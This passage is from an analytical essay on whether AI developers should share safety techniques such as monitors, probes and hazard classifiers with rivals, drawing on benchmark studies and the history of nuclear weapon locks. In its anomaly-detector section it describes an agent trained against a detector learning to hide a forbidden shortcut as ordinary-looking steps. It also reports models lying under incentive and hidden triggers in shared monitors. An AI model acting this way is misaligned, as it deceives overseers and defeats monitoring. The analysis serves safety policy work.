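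Even people who take more risk often lose only part of the safety gain. Modeling Cooperation cites seatbelts and bicycle helmets as cases where risk compensation usually reduces the benefit without eliminating it, but expects competition to make the effect worse in AI. Whipple, in *Redistributing Risk*, thought that many and perhaps most health and safety measures work without conspicuously shifting risk elsewhere, but admitted that nobody knew how common the exceptions were. If extra risk-taking by AI developers cancelled half of the monitor's benefit, sharing would still be worth 2.5 in the earlier example, which is enough to justify sharing the monitor if the giver loses little by doing so.

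Withholding also only delays risk compensation if the rival can build its own monitor. A developer that would triple its deployments with an American monitor would presumably do the same six months later with a Chinese one. The delay might be valuable during a crisis or just before an important advance. Otherwise, withholding just postpones both the extra deployments and the protection.

A leader could instead offer help in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary paper, models a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the other state stays out of the most dangerous part of the race. Each side has a reason to keep the bargain because the other can end it. When the rewards of winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two states is neither too large nor too small.

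Stafford and Trager take a more favourable view of nuclear history than Dodge and Hochberg do. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states received civilian nuclear technology in return for giving up weapons, and of roughly 40 countries able to build a bomb, only nine have done so. They acknowledge that military alliances also contributed.

Such a bargain over the monitor could limit how many agents the rival runs, or ban them from certain work, which would address risk compensation directly. But the rival could break this promise, so Dodge and Hochberg's objection about cheating would then apply. Stafford and Trager find that a bargain can survive without perfect monitoring of either side. But Dodge and Hochberg think that meaningful verification of AI is almost impossible against a hostile government, and would not accept the bargain on those terms.

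## Which safety techniques also make systems more capable

The case for withholding a safety technique depends partly on how much it would improve the rival's systems. A developer can measure this by applying the technique to a copy of a model and testing the copy against the original. The capability externality is the difference:

ΔC = C(with the technique) − C(without it)

C is the score on tests unrelated to safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest measuring accuracy at recognising photographs or reward earned in video games. For a language model, the tests might cover mathematics, programming and general knowledge. If the technique involves extra training, the original system should get an equal amount of ordinary training. Otherwise, evaluators will credit the technique with gains that any training would have brought.

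Test scores don't measure everything a rival gains from a safety technique. A technique may leave every answer unchanged but reduce the computing power or time needed to produce it, so the developer should also compare both with and without the technique. A good monitor may also greatly increase a model's readiness for deployment, meaning the share of the work it can do that its developer is willing to let it do.

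A before-and-after test covers one technique on one model. The broadest evidence comes instead from comparing many existing models with one another.

### A single score for general capability

*Safetywashing*, which appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, tested whether the models that do best on safety benchmarks are simply the most capable ones. The researchers took the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense puzzles. They rescaled each benchmark to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted mix of benchmarks on which the models differ most. Each model's capability score is its result on that mix:

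capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)_i

B is the table of rescaled results, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. PC₁ is the list of weights. With two benchmarks and equal weights of 0.71, a model one standard deviation above average on both would score 1.41, while a model as far above average on one as it is below on the other would score 0.

This one number captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single factor accounts for 79% of the variation among newer frontier models, so one score is still a reasonable summary.

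The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order and 0 no relation. They scored every safety benchmark so that a higher score means a safer model, and treated correlations below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average.

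| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising superhuman AI | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Recognising everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loan approvals | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
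| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Avoiding ethical violations in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.53 |
| Not repeating the user's opinions back to them | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge that could help with biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks in the study mostly tracked capability. A developer could raise its TruthfulQA score by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, the practice the study's title refers to. On the benchmarks in the lower half of the table, more capable models do little better or do worse.

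Whether a safety benchmark also tracks capability can depend on how its score is calculated. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model answers 90% of questions correctly and always reports 90% confidence, while another answers 60% correctly and always reports 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second because it also rewards accuracy. Across language models, performance on the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, compared with only 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

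Later work supports the main finding but gives reason to doubt some individual correlations. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured honesty separately from knowledge, whereas TruthfulQA mixes the two. The researchers gave each model a task, such as writing a press statement, that created an incentive to state a falsehood. They then asked it neutral questions to establish what it took to be true, and counted a lie where its statement contradicted those answers. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Several of the researchers had also worked on *Safetywashing*, so this is not a fully independent check.

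Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), who are independent researchers, ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models for *Safety, or Just Capability?*, an analysis they call exploratory. In one benchmark, models judge whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. Scores that gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge. For scores based only on how many safe records a model recognised as safe, the correlation was 0.16, down from 0.85 among the first nine models tested.

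The same study found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation across 18 models was 0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. *Safetywashing* used more than seven models, but its weaker correlations could still change with a different selection.

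### Why a correlation doesn't show what a technique does

These correlations compare different models, so they don't measure how a technique changes a given model. Suppose three models score 20, 50 and 80 for capability and 30, 60 and 90 for safety, a perfect correlation. If a technique adds 5 to each safety score and nothing to capability, the correlation is still perfect, although the technique is strictly safety-enhancing.

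A low correlation between a safety property and general capability can also mislead, because a technique that improves the property may still make the system more capable. Resistance to jailbreaks doesn't rise with general capability, but a developer might improve it by letting the model reason for longer before it answers, which would probably help with mathematics too.

The strongly negative correlations for weapons knowledge don't show how removing dangerous knowledge from a model would affect its other abilities. Capable models get worse safety scores on WMDP because they know more about most subjects, including biology and chemistry. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2, a much older OpenAI model, because GPT-2 couldn't help design a weapon at all.

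*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, comes closer to measuring the effect of a technique. It reports that extra training aimed at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability much more than general capability gains would have predicted. Some safety gains therefore don't come from making models more capable. But the training may also have added some capability, so the finding doesn't establish that ΔC was zero.

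### Training on human feedback

Training on human feedback is the clearest case of a safety technique that also makes systems more capable, because raters prefer cleverer summaries, answers and code. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that human feedback also improves search engines, advertising systems and translation software.

The correlation of 0.79 for MT-Bench fits this account, since it shows that people tend to prefer the answers of capable models. It doesn't show how much of that capability came from the feedback, and some of the best models without chat training did better on MT-Bench than many models with it.

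The companies' behaviour is further evidence. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) classified 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Improving human feedback was the largest category, at 39%. This technique also makes models more helpful and less likely to give offensive answers, so companies have good commercial reasons to invest in it and to release models trained with it.

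Some researchers acknowledge this side effect in their own work. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on reward modelling (training a model to predict people's ratings), says in its risk assessment that better reward modelling may bring further capability gains. It adds that the method may reduce the expertise needed to train a model for a particular task, so more people could build advanced systems. Rivals short of skilled engineers would benefit most from this.

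The effect on safety isn't uniformly good either. *Safetywashing* found that chat models were on average worse calibrated than models without chat training.

Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest training models on lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge, rather than on task preferences. This should add less capability but would still give the owner more control over the model's behavior. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that techniques for fine-grained control may make catastrophic misuse more likely, and recommends that alignment papers include a short assessment of this risk. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) also warns of deliberate misuse but doesn't call for the research to stop. A developer that wants to help a rival with little risk could share its written rules on what a model should refuse and keep its ratings and training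 software private.

### Interpretability

Interpretability research tries to explain what the computations inside a model do. A developer might use it to find a dangerous tendency before release. But understanding why one design works may also help an engineer build a better one, and this seems to have happened at least once.

Researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a language model that look for an earlier appearance of the current token and copy whatever followed it. If a text has already mentioned Marie Curie, an induction head helps the model produce "Curie" the next time it reaches "Marie". Induction heads are part of attention, the mechanism that compares each token with the others in the text. *HiPPO Zoo* (2026) explains that the amount of computation in standard attention typically rises with the square of the text's length. A text ten times as long therefore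 takes about 100 times as much computation.

State-space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of the text, so a text ten times as long takes only about ten times as much computation. But they were worse at language than models that use attention. According to *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), the designers of the H3 model traced this weakness to two tasks: recalling a token from earlier in the text and comparing tokens with each other. They combined a layer that keeps a short window of recent tokens with a layer that carries information across the whole text, and multiplied the layers' outputs so that one could adjust the other. H3 closed most of the gap in language performance with attention.

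The online post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* connects H3, a state-space model, to Anthropic's research on induction heads, which H3's designers drew on. Hyena builds on H3, and its designers wrote that their work "would not have been possible without" research that included studies of how attention-based models work internally. Mamba's designers later tested their state-space model on an induction task.

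An acknowledgement doesn't show how much difference the research made. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), the paper that introduced H3, also thanks a colleague, Albert Gu, for discussing the architecture. Researchers were studying small recall tasks before anyone had described induction heads, so H3 might have appeared anyway. The post concludes that the H3 and Hyena papers probably won't bring advanced AI much closer, but that they are a sign the risk is real.

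Research meant to make models easier to understand may also have harmed safety by contributing to a kind of model that is harder to understand. *HiPPO Zoo* notes that the memory of these newer models is hard to isolate and interpret.

Delaney and colleagues nevertheless consider interpretability research relatively unproblematic to publish. Much of it can be done without the giver's best models. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?*, an analysis of 477 safety papers and posts, classified 86.5% of the interpretability work as needing no frontier model for its main result. An AI model did the classifying, so the figure is approximate. Sharing tools and findings from old, public models gives a rival little information about the newest ones, though H3 suggests that even a finding about old models can inspire a new design.

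### Hazard classifiers

A hazard classifier usually works outside the model and only decides whether an input or answer may pass, so it doesn't make the model better at its tasks. It may make the whole system slightly worse, because false alarms block good answers and every check takes some computing power.

A shared classifier can still add to a rival's capabilities if it is itself a capable model. In the test by Wang and colleagues, models with more general knowledge also tended to be better at judging records of agents' actions, so developers have a reason to build classifiers from strong models. A rival given a large language model trained to spot hazards could retrain it for other work. Sharing a linear probe or a small classifier carries much less of this risk.

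A classifier can also let a developer relax cruder safeguards. Suppose a model refuses every question about viruses because its developer can't reliably separate vaccine research from attempts to build a weapon. With a better classifier, the developer could allow most of the questions. Biologists would then have more reason to pay for the model, even though it would contain no new information.

### Anomaly detectors

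An anomaly detector that only reads a model's activations doesn't change what the model computes, so the change in capability (ΔC) is zero by construction until an alarm interrupts the work. The same is true of a monitor that reads an agent's logs.

Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted the accuracy of image classifiers against their ability to detect anomalies. Among ordinary classifiers, the more accurate ones were also better at detecting anomalies. But some methods improved detection beyond what accuracy would predict, without substantially increasing accuracy.

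A researcher can improve an anomaly detector by improving the underlying model or by changing how it scores each case. Training the model first on a large general dataset can help it detect anomalies, but also makes the model more accurate overall. Replacing ordinary distance with Mahalanobis distance changes only the score. A developer that wants to help a rival without making its systems more capable should share the scoring method but not the improved model.

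However, image classifiers are very different from agents, and *Safetywashing* left out anomaly detection because the field lacked well-established benchmarks. The belief that an agent monitor adds no capability is based mainly on how these monitors work.

The recipient can also use the detector's scores to choose training data. For example, it could discard the candidate texts with the highest perplexity, many of which will be garbled or broken.

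A developer could also use an anomaly detector to look for unusual cases. Suppose its agent completes 10,000 sessions a month and fails in 50 of them. An engineer who reviews 100 sessions at random will find half a failure on average. If the detector flags 100 sessions and 30 of them are failures, an engineer who reviews those will find 60 times as many. The developer can then train the agent on corrected versions of the failed sessions. Where the failures are plain malfunctions, this would make the agent better at its job as well as safer.

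**Training the agent on the score.** A more direct use is to subtract the anomaly score from the agent's reward during training:

reward = task score − λ × anomaly score

Here λ sets how heavily training penalises unusual behaviour. Let λ be 1, and suppose the agent can do a job in three ways:

| Way of doing the job | Task score | Anomaly score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The normal procedure | 10 | 2 | 8 |
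| A forbidden shortcut | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| The same shortcut, split into ordinary-looking steps | 12 | 1 | 11 |

When a developer trains an agent using an anomaly detector, the result depends on what the agent tries. If it only ever tries the normal procedure and an open shortcut, it learns to follow the normal procedure. If it happens to try hiding the shortcut, it learns to do that instead. Its task scores then rise and the detector no longer works against it, so the developer has gained a little capability and lost much of the safety. Keeping another detector out of training would give the developer some chance of noticing the hidden shortcut.

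Changing the minus sign to a plus makes the formula reward unfamiliar situations. Researchers have used such bonuses to make game-playing agents explore. One version measures novelty by how badly a network predicts an output for a new situation, which is similar to the reconstruction error that some anomaly detectors use. This uses anomaly scores to increase capability, but the method is public, so a rival can try it without anyone else's monitor.

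A safety technique may benefit a rival most by letting it deploy a system that it would otherwise keep in the laboratory. Suppose each session of an agent earns $5, and one session in 10,000 causes an accident costing $100,000. The expected cost of accidents is then $10 a session, so the developer keeps the agent in the laboratory. A monitor that prevents 60% of accidents lowers this cost to $4. If false alarms stop 1% of sessions and those sessions earn nothing, average earnings are $4.95, and the developer makes $0.95 a session without changing the model.

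A monitor that prevented only 40% of accidents would leave a cost of $6, and the agent's deployment would not change. Improving a detector may therefore have no effect on deployment until it prevents enough accidents (here about 50%), and then increase deployment sharply.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) has a more general way to describe this. It calls the highest level of capability that a developer can safely deploy its safety range, and the level it has reached its capability frontier. For a developer that refuses to exceed its safety range,

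usable capability = the smaller of its capability frontier and its safety range

Suppose a developer's frontier is 80 and its safety range is 50. A monitor that extends the range to 60 adds 10 to what the developer can use. If its frontier were 40, the monitor would add nothing, because the developer could already deploy everything it had. A reckless developer would deploy all 80 with or without the monitor, so it would gain safety but no usable capability. Sharing the monitor therefore adds most to what a rival can deploy when the rival is cautious and has a powerful model that it doesn't trust. How much of the safety gain remains then depends on risk compensation.

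*From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that alignment problems may also hold back capability, because a developer can't make good use of an uncontrollable system for automated research. If so, a good monitor could help a developer build its next model sooner, as well as sell its current one sooner.

These are arguments about incentives. A developer could measure the effect by recording which tasks it allows its agents to do before and after it installs a monitor. It would need to use its most capable agents, because a weak model may be unable to evade any monitor and is therefore a poor test. In the analysis of 477 papers and posts, monitoring and control had the largest share of work that depended on frontier models, though that share was only 8.9%.

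### Removing knowledge, filtering data and marking output

Removing hazardous knowledge from a trained model, often called unlearning, is meant to make the model less capable in a narrow field. Delaney and colleagues found only two papers on unlearning among their 80. The main side effect is likely to be the loss of useful knowledge, because knowing how viruses spread helps people make vaccines as well as weapons.

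Unlearning could still help a rival. A method that deletes chosen knowledge might also delete outdated or false information. If a developer was holding back a model because of its weapons knowledge, unlearning could let the developer sell it to more customers or publish the weights. The method is safer to share than the list of things to forget, since the list reveals which knowledge is dangerous.

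A developer can instead filter hazardous documents out of the training data, so that the model never learns from them. If 100,000 of one billion documents are hazardous, a filter that catches 90% of these and wrongly removes 1% of the rest will delete 90,000 hazardous documents and about ten million harmless ones. Losing a random 1% of the documents would hardly affect the model, but if most of the ten million are about microbiology, the model will be noticeably worse at that subject.

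Sharing a filter could help a rival build more capable models, because the rival could repurpose it. With new labels, software that sorts a billion documents by hazard can sort them by quality, and training on better data improves models. A rival would gain less from a written list of subjects to exclude.

Watermarking hides a statistical pattern in a model's output so that others can recognise the output. One method secretly divides the possible tokens into two halves before each choice and makes the model favour one half. Ordinary text of 200 tokens would contain about 100 from the favoured half, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 140 is almost six standard deviations higher, so it almost certainly carries the watermark.

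Watermarking pushes a model towards certain tokens, which can only leave its answers as good as before or slightly worse. It can still help later models indirectly, because too much machine-written text in the training data can harm a model, and a developer that recognises its own output can exclude it. A watermark may also help with deployment where customers or the law require labels on AI-generated text. Rivals could agree on a standard for detection while each keeps secret the key that determines its own pattern.

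### The techniques compared

The table rates the evidence on capability and deployment, not on whether each technique reduces risk.

| Technique | Effect on general performance | Effect on deployability | Safest form to share | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | Often a gain, because raters reward better answers | Large gain | Written rules on what to refuse, without ratings or training software | Fairly strong on the direction, weak on the size |
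| Interpretability | Usually none, but findings can inspire better designs | Some gain if it finds faults before release | Tools and findings from old, public models | Moderate: H3 and Hyena are documented cases, but how much interpretability contributed is unclear |
| Hazard classifiers | None, or a slight loss from false alarms | Gain where fear of misuse delays a release | Definitions of the hazards, or a small classifier | Moderate on performance, because it follows from the design; weak on deployment |
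| Anomaly detectors | None directly; a possible gain if the scores guide training | Potentially large for a cautious developer, little for a reckless one | The scoring method, without a trained detector or logs | Moderate for image classifiers; weak for agents and for deployment |
| Removal of hazardous knowledge | Loss in the chosen field and perhaps in related ones | Gain where dangerous knowledge delays a release | The method, without the list of what to remove | Weak: correlations show what capable models know, not what removal does |
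| Filtering of training data | Loss in the filtered subjects; a possible gain if the recipient reuses the filter to improve data quality | Similar to removal of knowledge | A list of subjects to exclude, without the filter | Weak: reasoning from how filters work |
| Watermarking | None, or a slight loss | Small gain where text needs a label | A detection standard, without the secret key | Weak: reasoning from how watermarks work |

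## Whether a mechanism can be handed over without exposing secrets

A developer that wants to help a rival still has to work out which secrets the help would reveal. The United States faced this problem for more than forty years with the devices that prevent accidental and unauthorised nuclear explosions, and scholars know much more about those decisions than about any comparable ones in AI.

### Locks and sensors on nuclear weapons

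A permissive action link (PAL) prevents anyone from arming or firing a weapon without first entering an authorised code, according to the U.S. Air Force. The earliest version was a three-digit combination lock, and a later one had four digits so that two people could each know half the code. By the 1980s, the most advanced locks took 12-digit codes and disabled the weapon after too many wrong entries. Engineers had also moved the locks from the weapon's outer circuitry to deep inside the weapon.

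An environmental sensing device guards mainly against accidents. It keeps a warhead unarmed until it detects the conditions of a real flight, which for a missile are strong acceleration, then free fall, then deceleration. A warhead that falls off a lorry therefore stays unarmed. The device resembles a monitor that compares an agent's tool calls with a normal sequence, except that it blocks arming by default and allows it only if the sequence is normal.

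An engineer can explain a combination lock without mentioning the warhead. But helping to design a flight sensor requires knowing how the missile flies, and helping to install a modern lock requires knowing a good deal about the inside of the weapon.

### Four decisions to share or withhold

In *Keep your enemies safer*, Ding (2024) asks why the United States gave such technology to some nuclear states and withheld it from others. He reconstructs four cases from archives and interviews with participants.

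| Recipient | Years | Technology | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic | Shared |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared |

Hostility alone can't explain this pattern. The United States helped the Soviet Union in the years of the Berlin Wall and the Cuban missile crisis, but withheld the technology from Pakistan even after the two countries became partners in the war in Afghanistan.

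Ding's explanation starts with the technology. For a basic lock, the recipient mostly needs the idea. The economist Thomas Schelling said of the early PALs that once you had the concept, a 12-year-old could understand the mechanics within minutes. American officials could therefore share the idea without saying anything about American warheads.

A complex device also requires tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how that people pass on by working together. A drawing doesn't show which designs the engineers tried and abandoned, or how they recognised a misleading test result. To share this knowledge, engineers from both sides have to talk at length about how the device fits into a weapon, and any of these conversations could reveal too much. According to Ding, scientists can do this only if they trust each other, and they build that trust by first working together on other technical problems.

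The Russian case shows how such help can work. Under an agreement signed in 1994, American scientists helped their Russian colleagues build an automated system that tracked the location and condition of warheads. The Americans often told the Russians that a particular approach would fail, without saying what the United States had built instead. A warning like that is useful only if the listener believes it and the speaker understands the listener's project. American and Chinese scientists had less common ground. A chief scientist at Sandia, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, recalled that Chinese scientists had confused PALs with a different device.

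The recipient may also fear sabotage and the exposure of its own secrets. Pakistani officials reportedly suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that Washington could use to disable their weapons. A state that builds a basic lock from a description knows what is in it, but it can't easily rule out a hidden switch in a complex device that foreign engineers designed. Letting those engineers install the device would also show them the inside of its warheads.

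### Trust between engineers or between governments

Four cases are too few to separate Ding's explanation from competing ones, especially when the same country is the giver in all four. American and Russian engineers trusted each other in the 1990s, but their governments were also on unusually good terms. American relations with China had worsened after the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989, and Pakistan had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Political trust would predict the outcomes of the last three cases about as well as trust between engineers does.

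Politics plays a larger part in a participant's memoir. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes decades of contact between Chinese weapons scientists and Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory that Hecker directed from 1986 to 1997. In the early 1980s Harold Agnew, a former director, visited China's nuclear test site and brought home a request for help with PALs. Department of Energy officials refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't allow it, which Agnew considered very short-sighted. In Hecker's account, the officials didn't mention the risk that the engineers might reveal secrets.

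According to Danny Stillman of Los Alamos, Chinese scientists asked for help with an older generation of PALs in the early 1990s and didn't get it either. This is hard to reconcile with Ding's theory, because the oldest locks were simple enough to explain in a conversation. If complexity had been the only obstacle, Washington could have offered help with those locks.

The two countries' scientists also had personal contact. Chinese scientists had been visiting Los Alamos since 1978, and by 1994 Hecker and his colleagues were touring Chinese weapons institutes and recommending joint work on weapons safety. The State Department instead limited the new programme to non-proliferation and nuclear safeguards, and six government bodies supervised it. Hecker writes that Los Alamos lost its close ties with the Chinese weapons scientists as a result. In his account, the governments' distrust came first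 and kept the engineers from building the trust that complex transfers require.

The same programme also provides some of the best evidence for Ding's argument. In June 1998 the United States and China demonstrated a system for protecting nuclear materials at a civilian institute in Beijing. The Americans supplied cameras, metal detectors, encrypted locks and barcodes, and the Chinese supplied the building and some of the measuring equipment. None of the equipment touched a warhead. The two countries could therefore share equipment that stayed outside the weapon but not devices that went inside it, though political trust was equally low in both cases.

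The programme ended after a congressional committee's 1999 report accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Researchers have since disputed many of the report's claims. Ding's theory seems better at explaining how the successful transfers worked than why Washington refused even the simple ones.

Withholding the locks may not have kept them from China for long. In 1994 Hecker and his colleagues told the Department of Energy that Russia might already have helped China with PALs.

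Hecker's account also shows how hard it is to judge a rival's need for safety. In October 1994 Chinese scientists told his group that they wanted a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. China carried out a test that same week, and Hecker later learned from a Harvard researcher's book that its purpose was to demonstrate the principles of a more advanced warhead, which the scientists had not mentioned. They had told the truth about safety, though, since a test in 1996 demonstrated a real improvement, the use of explosives that rarely go off by accident.

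### From hardware to software

In satellite communications, a less secretive field, Intelsat ran the first global network. This international consortium, founded in 1964 under American leadership, shared detailed instructions for building ground stations, and by 1979 the Soviet Union, Cuba and Romania were using its stations. But the United States restricted exports of launch technology, because satellite rockets have much in common with ballistic missiles. As the ground stations became more complex, Intelsat had to change its training from lectures to discussions of each operator's problems, as Ding's theory would predict.

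Cooperation on satellites proved hard to keep separate from help with rockets. Hecker recounts how two American companies, Loral and Hughes, launched civilian satellites on Chinese rockets in the 1990s. The companies were protecting their own satellites, but investigators later claimed that China had gained significant help in making its rockets more reliable, and by extension its missiles, because the same know-how applies to both. Loral paid $14 million and Hughes $32 million to settle the charges.

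A nuclear lock works only after someone has built it into a warhead, so a stolen drawing is of limited use. By contrast, a recipient of monitoring software can copy it in seconds, install it on all its servers and pass it on to a third country.

In other respects software is easier to share. Its code records many of the choices that a nuclear engineer would have had to explain in person, and the recipient can run it repeatedly to see what it does. A developer can also write a version for an old, public model without discussing its newest one. So the tacit knowledge that slowed nuclear transfers probably matters less for a simple monitor than it did for a lock inside a warhead. It may matter just as much for a detector that reads activations, because someone has to fit the detector to a particular model.

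Ding, like Karson Elmgren of RAND, thinks that contact between experts now would make it easier to share AI safety techniques later. In Wang's interview *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (2025), Ding points out that experts had this kind of contact during the Cold War even while political leaders distrusted each other. But such contact has to be maintained. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI 2026) reports that strategic competition has derailed official American and Chinese engagement on nuclear security, ten years after the two countries opened a joint centre near Beijing. Experts met there for unofficial talks in July 2026.

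### What each part of a detector reveals

Rivals can easily adopt a published detection method. Sharing a finished detector can expose secrets, and some of its parts reveal more than others.

The number of weights in a linear probe reveals the size of the layer it reads, which a developer may prefer to keep secret. The probe may also be useless to the recipient, because two models can store the same information in different places even when their layers are the same size.

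*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested this on two open models, one from Meta and one from the French company Mistral. Both have 32 layers with 4,096 activations each. The researchers trained probes on trivia tasks and measured them by AUROC, the percentage chance that a probe scores a random case of the kind it looks for above a random case of the other kind. Guessing gives 50. The probes averaged 96.6 on the model they were trained on and 48.0 on the other.

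The same researchers raised the second figure to 94.0 with 300 anchors, which are reference inputs that both models process. The probe now takes as input how similar the activations are to those each anchor produces, rather than the activations themselves.

An example with two activations and one anchor shows why this helps. In model A, a new input produces the activations (1, 0) and the anchor produces (0.6, 0.8). Model B stores the same information with the two positions swapped, so the input produces (0, 1) and the anchor (0.8, 0.6). A probe that reads the first activation gets 1 from A and 0 from B. The similarity, which here is the sum of the products of matching entries, is the same in both:

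A: 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6

B: 0 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.6

To share an anchored probe, a developer would hand over the anchors and one weight for each. The anchors could be public text, and the number of weights would no longer reveal the size of the layer. The recipient would compute its own similarities and wouldn't have to show anyone its activations. The probe would still reveal what the developer is looking for.

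Another approach learns a translation between two models' activations. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) transferred probes from a very small model to a somewhat larger one of the same family. The probes worked reasonably well on most datasets, but the ones for programming code and for human languages needed retraining. Learning the translation requires both models' activations for the same texts, so two rivals would have to show them to each other or to a third party, which reveals more than sharing anchors does.

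Rivals have much less to hide if their models descend from the same public one. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The probes still worked, unchanged, on versions of those models that DeepSeek had trained further to imitate its own reasoning model. In the Llama case, a probe trained on an American company's model worked on a Chinese company's version of it. Since anyone can download the original model, the probe exposes almost nothing new about its internals. The most advanced developers, however, train their own base models and keep them private.

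Sometimes a developer can leave out activations. Tsatsos found that, on one of his test sets, the probes outscored a text-only classifier by 0.03 to 0.20, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. Where the difference is only 0.03, a developer could share the text classifier and lose little accuracy.

An anomaly detector's threshold reveals how many false alarms its owner will tolerate and, together with the number of sessions, roughly how many alerts the owner's staff must handle. But it is nearly useless to a rival. A threshold of 2.5 suits the features and baseline of the developer that set it, and the recipient has to choose its own.

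The logs that make up the baseline contain the most secrets. Logs of the agent that repairs web pages would include customers' names, server addresses and the agent's permissions. They would also show how long the agent spends on each job and how often it fails, from which a competitor could judge how good it is.

A developer could share a summary of the logs instead. A Mahalanobis detector with n features needs only n averages and n(n + 1)/2 variances and covariances. For example, a detector that tracks the number of connections and the number of edited files needs five numbers. These show how busy a typical session is but don't identify any customer. A summary of activations is far longer and reveals more, because it describes how the model works.

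Even a summary can help a rival extract secrets from data it already has. In 1996 Sandia proposed a joint seismic experiment with China to help monitor the ban on nuclear tests. The Chinese institute involved declined, reportedly because the results could have helped the Americans work out the size of past Chinese tests. Similarly, a rival that has already collected some of a developer's network traffic might understand it much better if it also had the baseline.

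The most valuable examples for training a hazard classifier are often real failures, so sharing them would reveal the developer's known weaknesses. They may also include users' private conversations or dangerous technical content, which the developer would have to keep from outsiders anyway.

In general, knowledge of a detector can help people who wish to avoid it, even when it reveals no trade secrets.

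### Hidden switches in a monitor

A developer that receives a monitor from a rival has the same worry as the Pakistani officials. A trained classifier may contain millions or billions of weights, and nobody can read them and list everything the classifier will do. A hidden trigger could make the monitor ignore certain behaviour or, if it can halt agents, stop the recipient's whole business whenever the giver chose.

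To limit this danger, the recipient could run the monitor on machines with no outside connection, so that no data can leave and no commands can arrive. It could also accept a detector that only reports a score, and write its own code to decide when to stop an agent. A faulty or sabotaged detector might then miss an escape or raise false alarms, but it couldn't halt anything on its own. Retraining the detector from scratch protects the recipient even better, which is another reason to share methods rather than finished products.

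The history of encryption standards supports openness as a defence. Between 1997 and 2000 the American standards institute NIST chose a new encryption standard through an international contest. Cryptographers from many countries attacked each other's entries in public, and governments and companies around the world adopted the winning Belgian design. NIST eventually withdrew a different standard, a method for generating random numbers that the National Security Agency had promoted, after cryptographers came to suspect that it contained a backdoor.

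Users of encryption can publish the method because their security depends on a separate secret key, which each of them chooses and can change at any time. A detector is harder to separate into a public method and a small secret. Open inspection would reassure the recipient, but it could harm the giver more than it would harm a cryptographer.

### Ways to share less

American and Russian scientists worked on a similar problem with warheads. To confirm that a container held weapons-grade plutonium, an inspector would normally need measurements that also revealed classified details. In 2000, scientists demonstrated an "information barrier" at Los Alamos. The device measured the radiation behind shielding, checked a condition agreed in advance, such as whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes was below 0.1, and showed the inspector only a yes or a no. The participants thought the method was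 workable, but the two governments never used it to verify an agreement.

AI developers have several comparable options, which differ in what they still reveal. Most have little or no public record of use between frontier developers.

A developer can publish a method, and a rival can then train the detector on its own model and logs. The rival learns which method the developer considers worth publishing, and perhaps which one it uses. Frontier developers already retrain their own probes for new models, so training the detector would be familiar work.

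This leaves out tacit knowledge, such as which layer to read or how to find hazardous sessions in a supposedly clean baseline. An engineer could share some of it the way the Americans helped the Russians. Telling a rival that probes on the last layer performed badly would save it weeks of work without revealing which layer performed well.

A developer can share synthetic examples instead of real logs. It might write a thousand sessions with fictional customers and servers, including fifty in which the agent misbehaves. A rival still learns which kinds of failure the developer worries about. If a model trained on real logs writes the examples, it may also reproduce real names or addresses, so someone has to check them.

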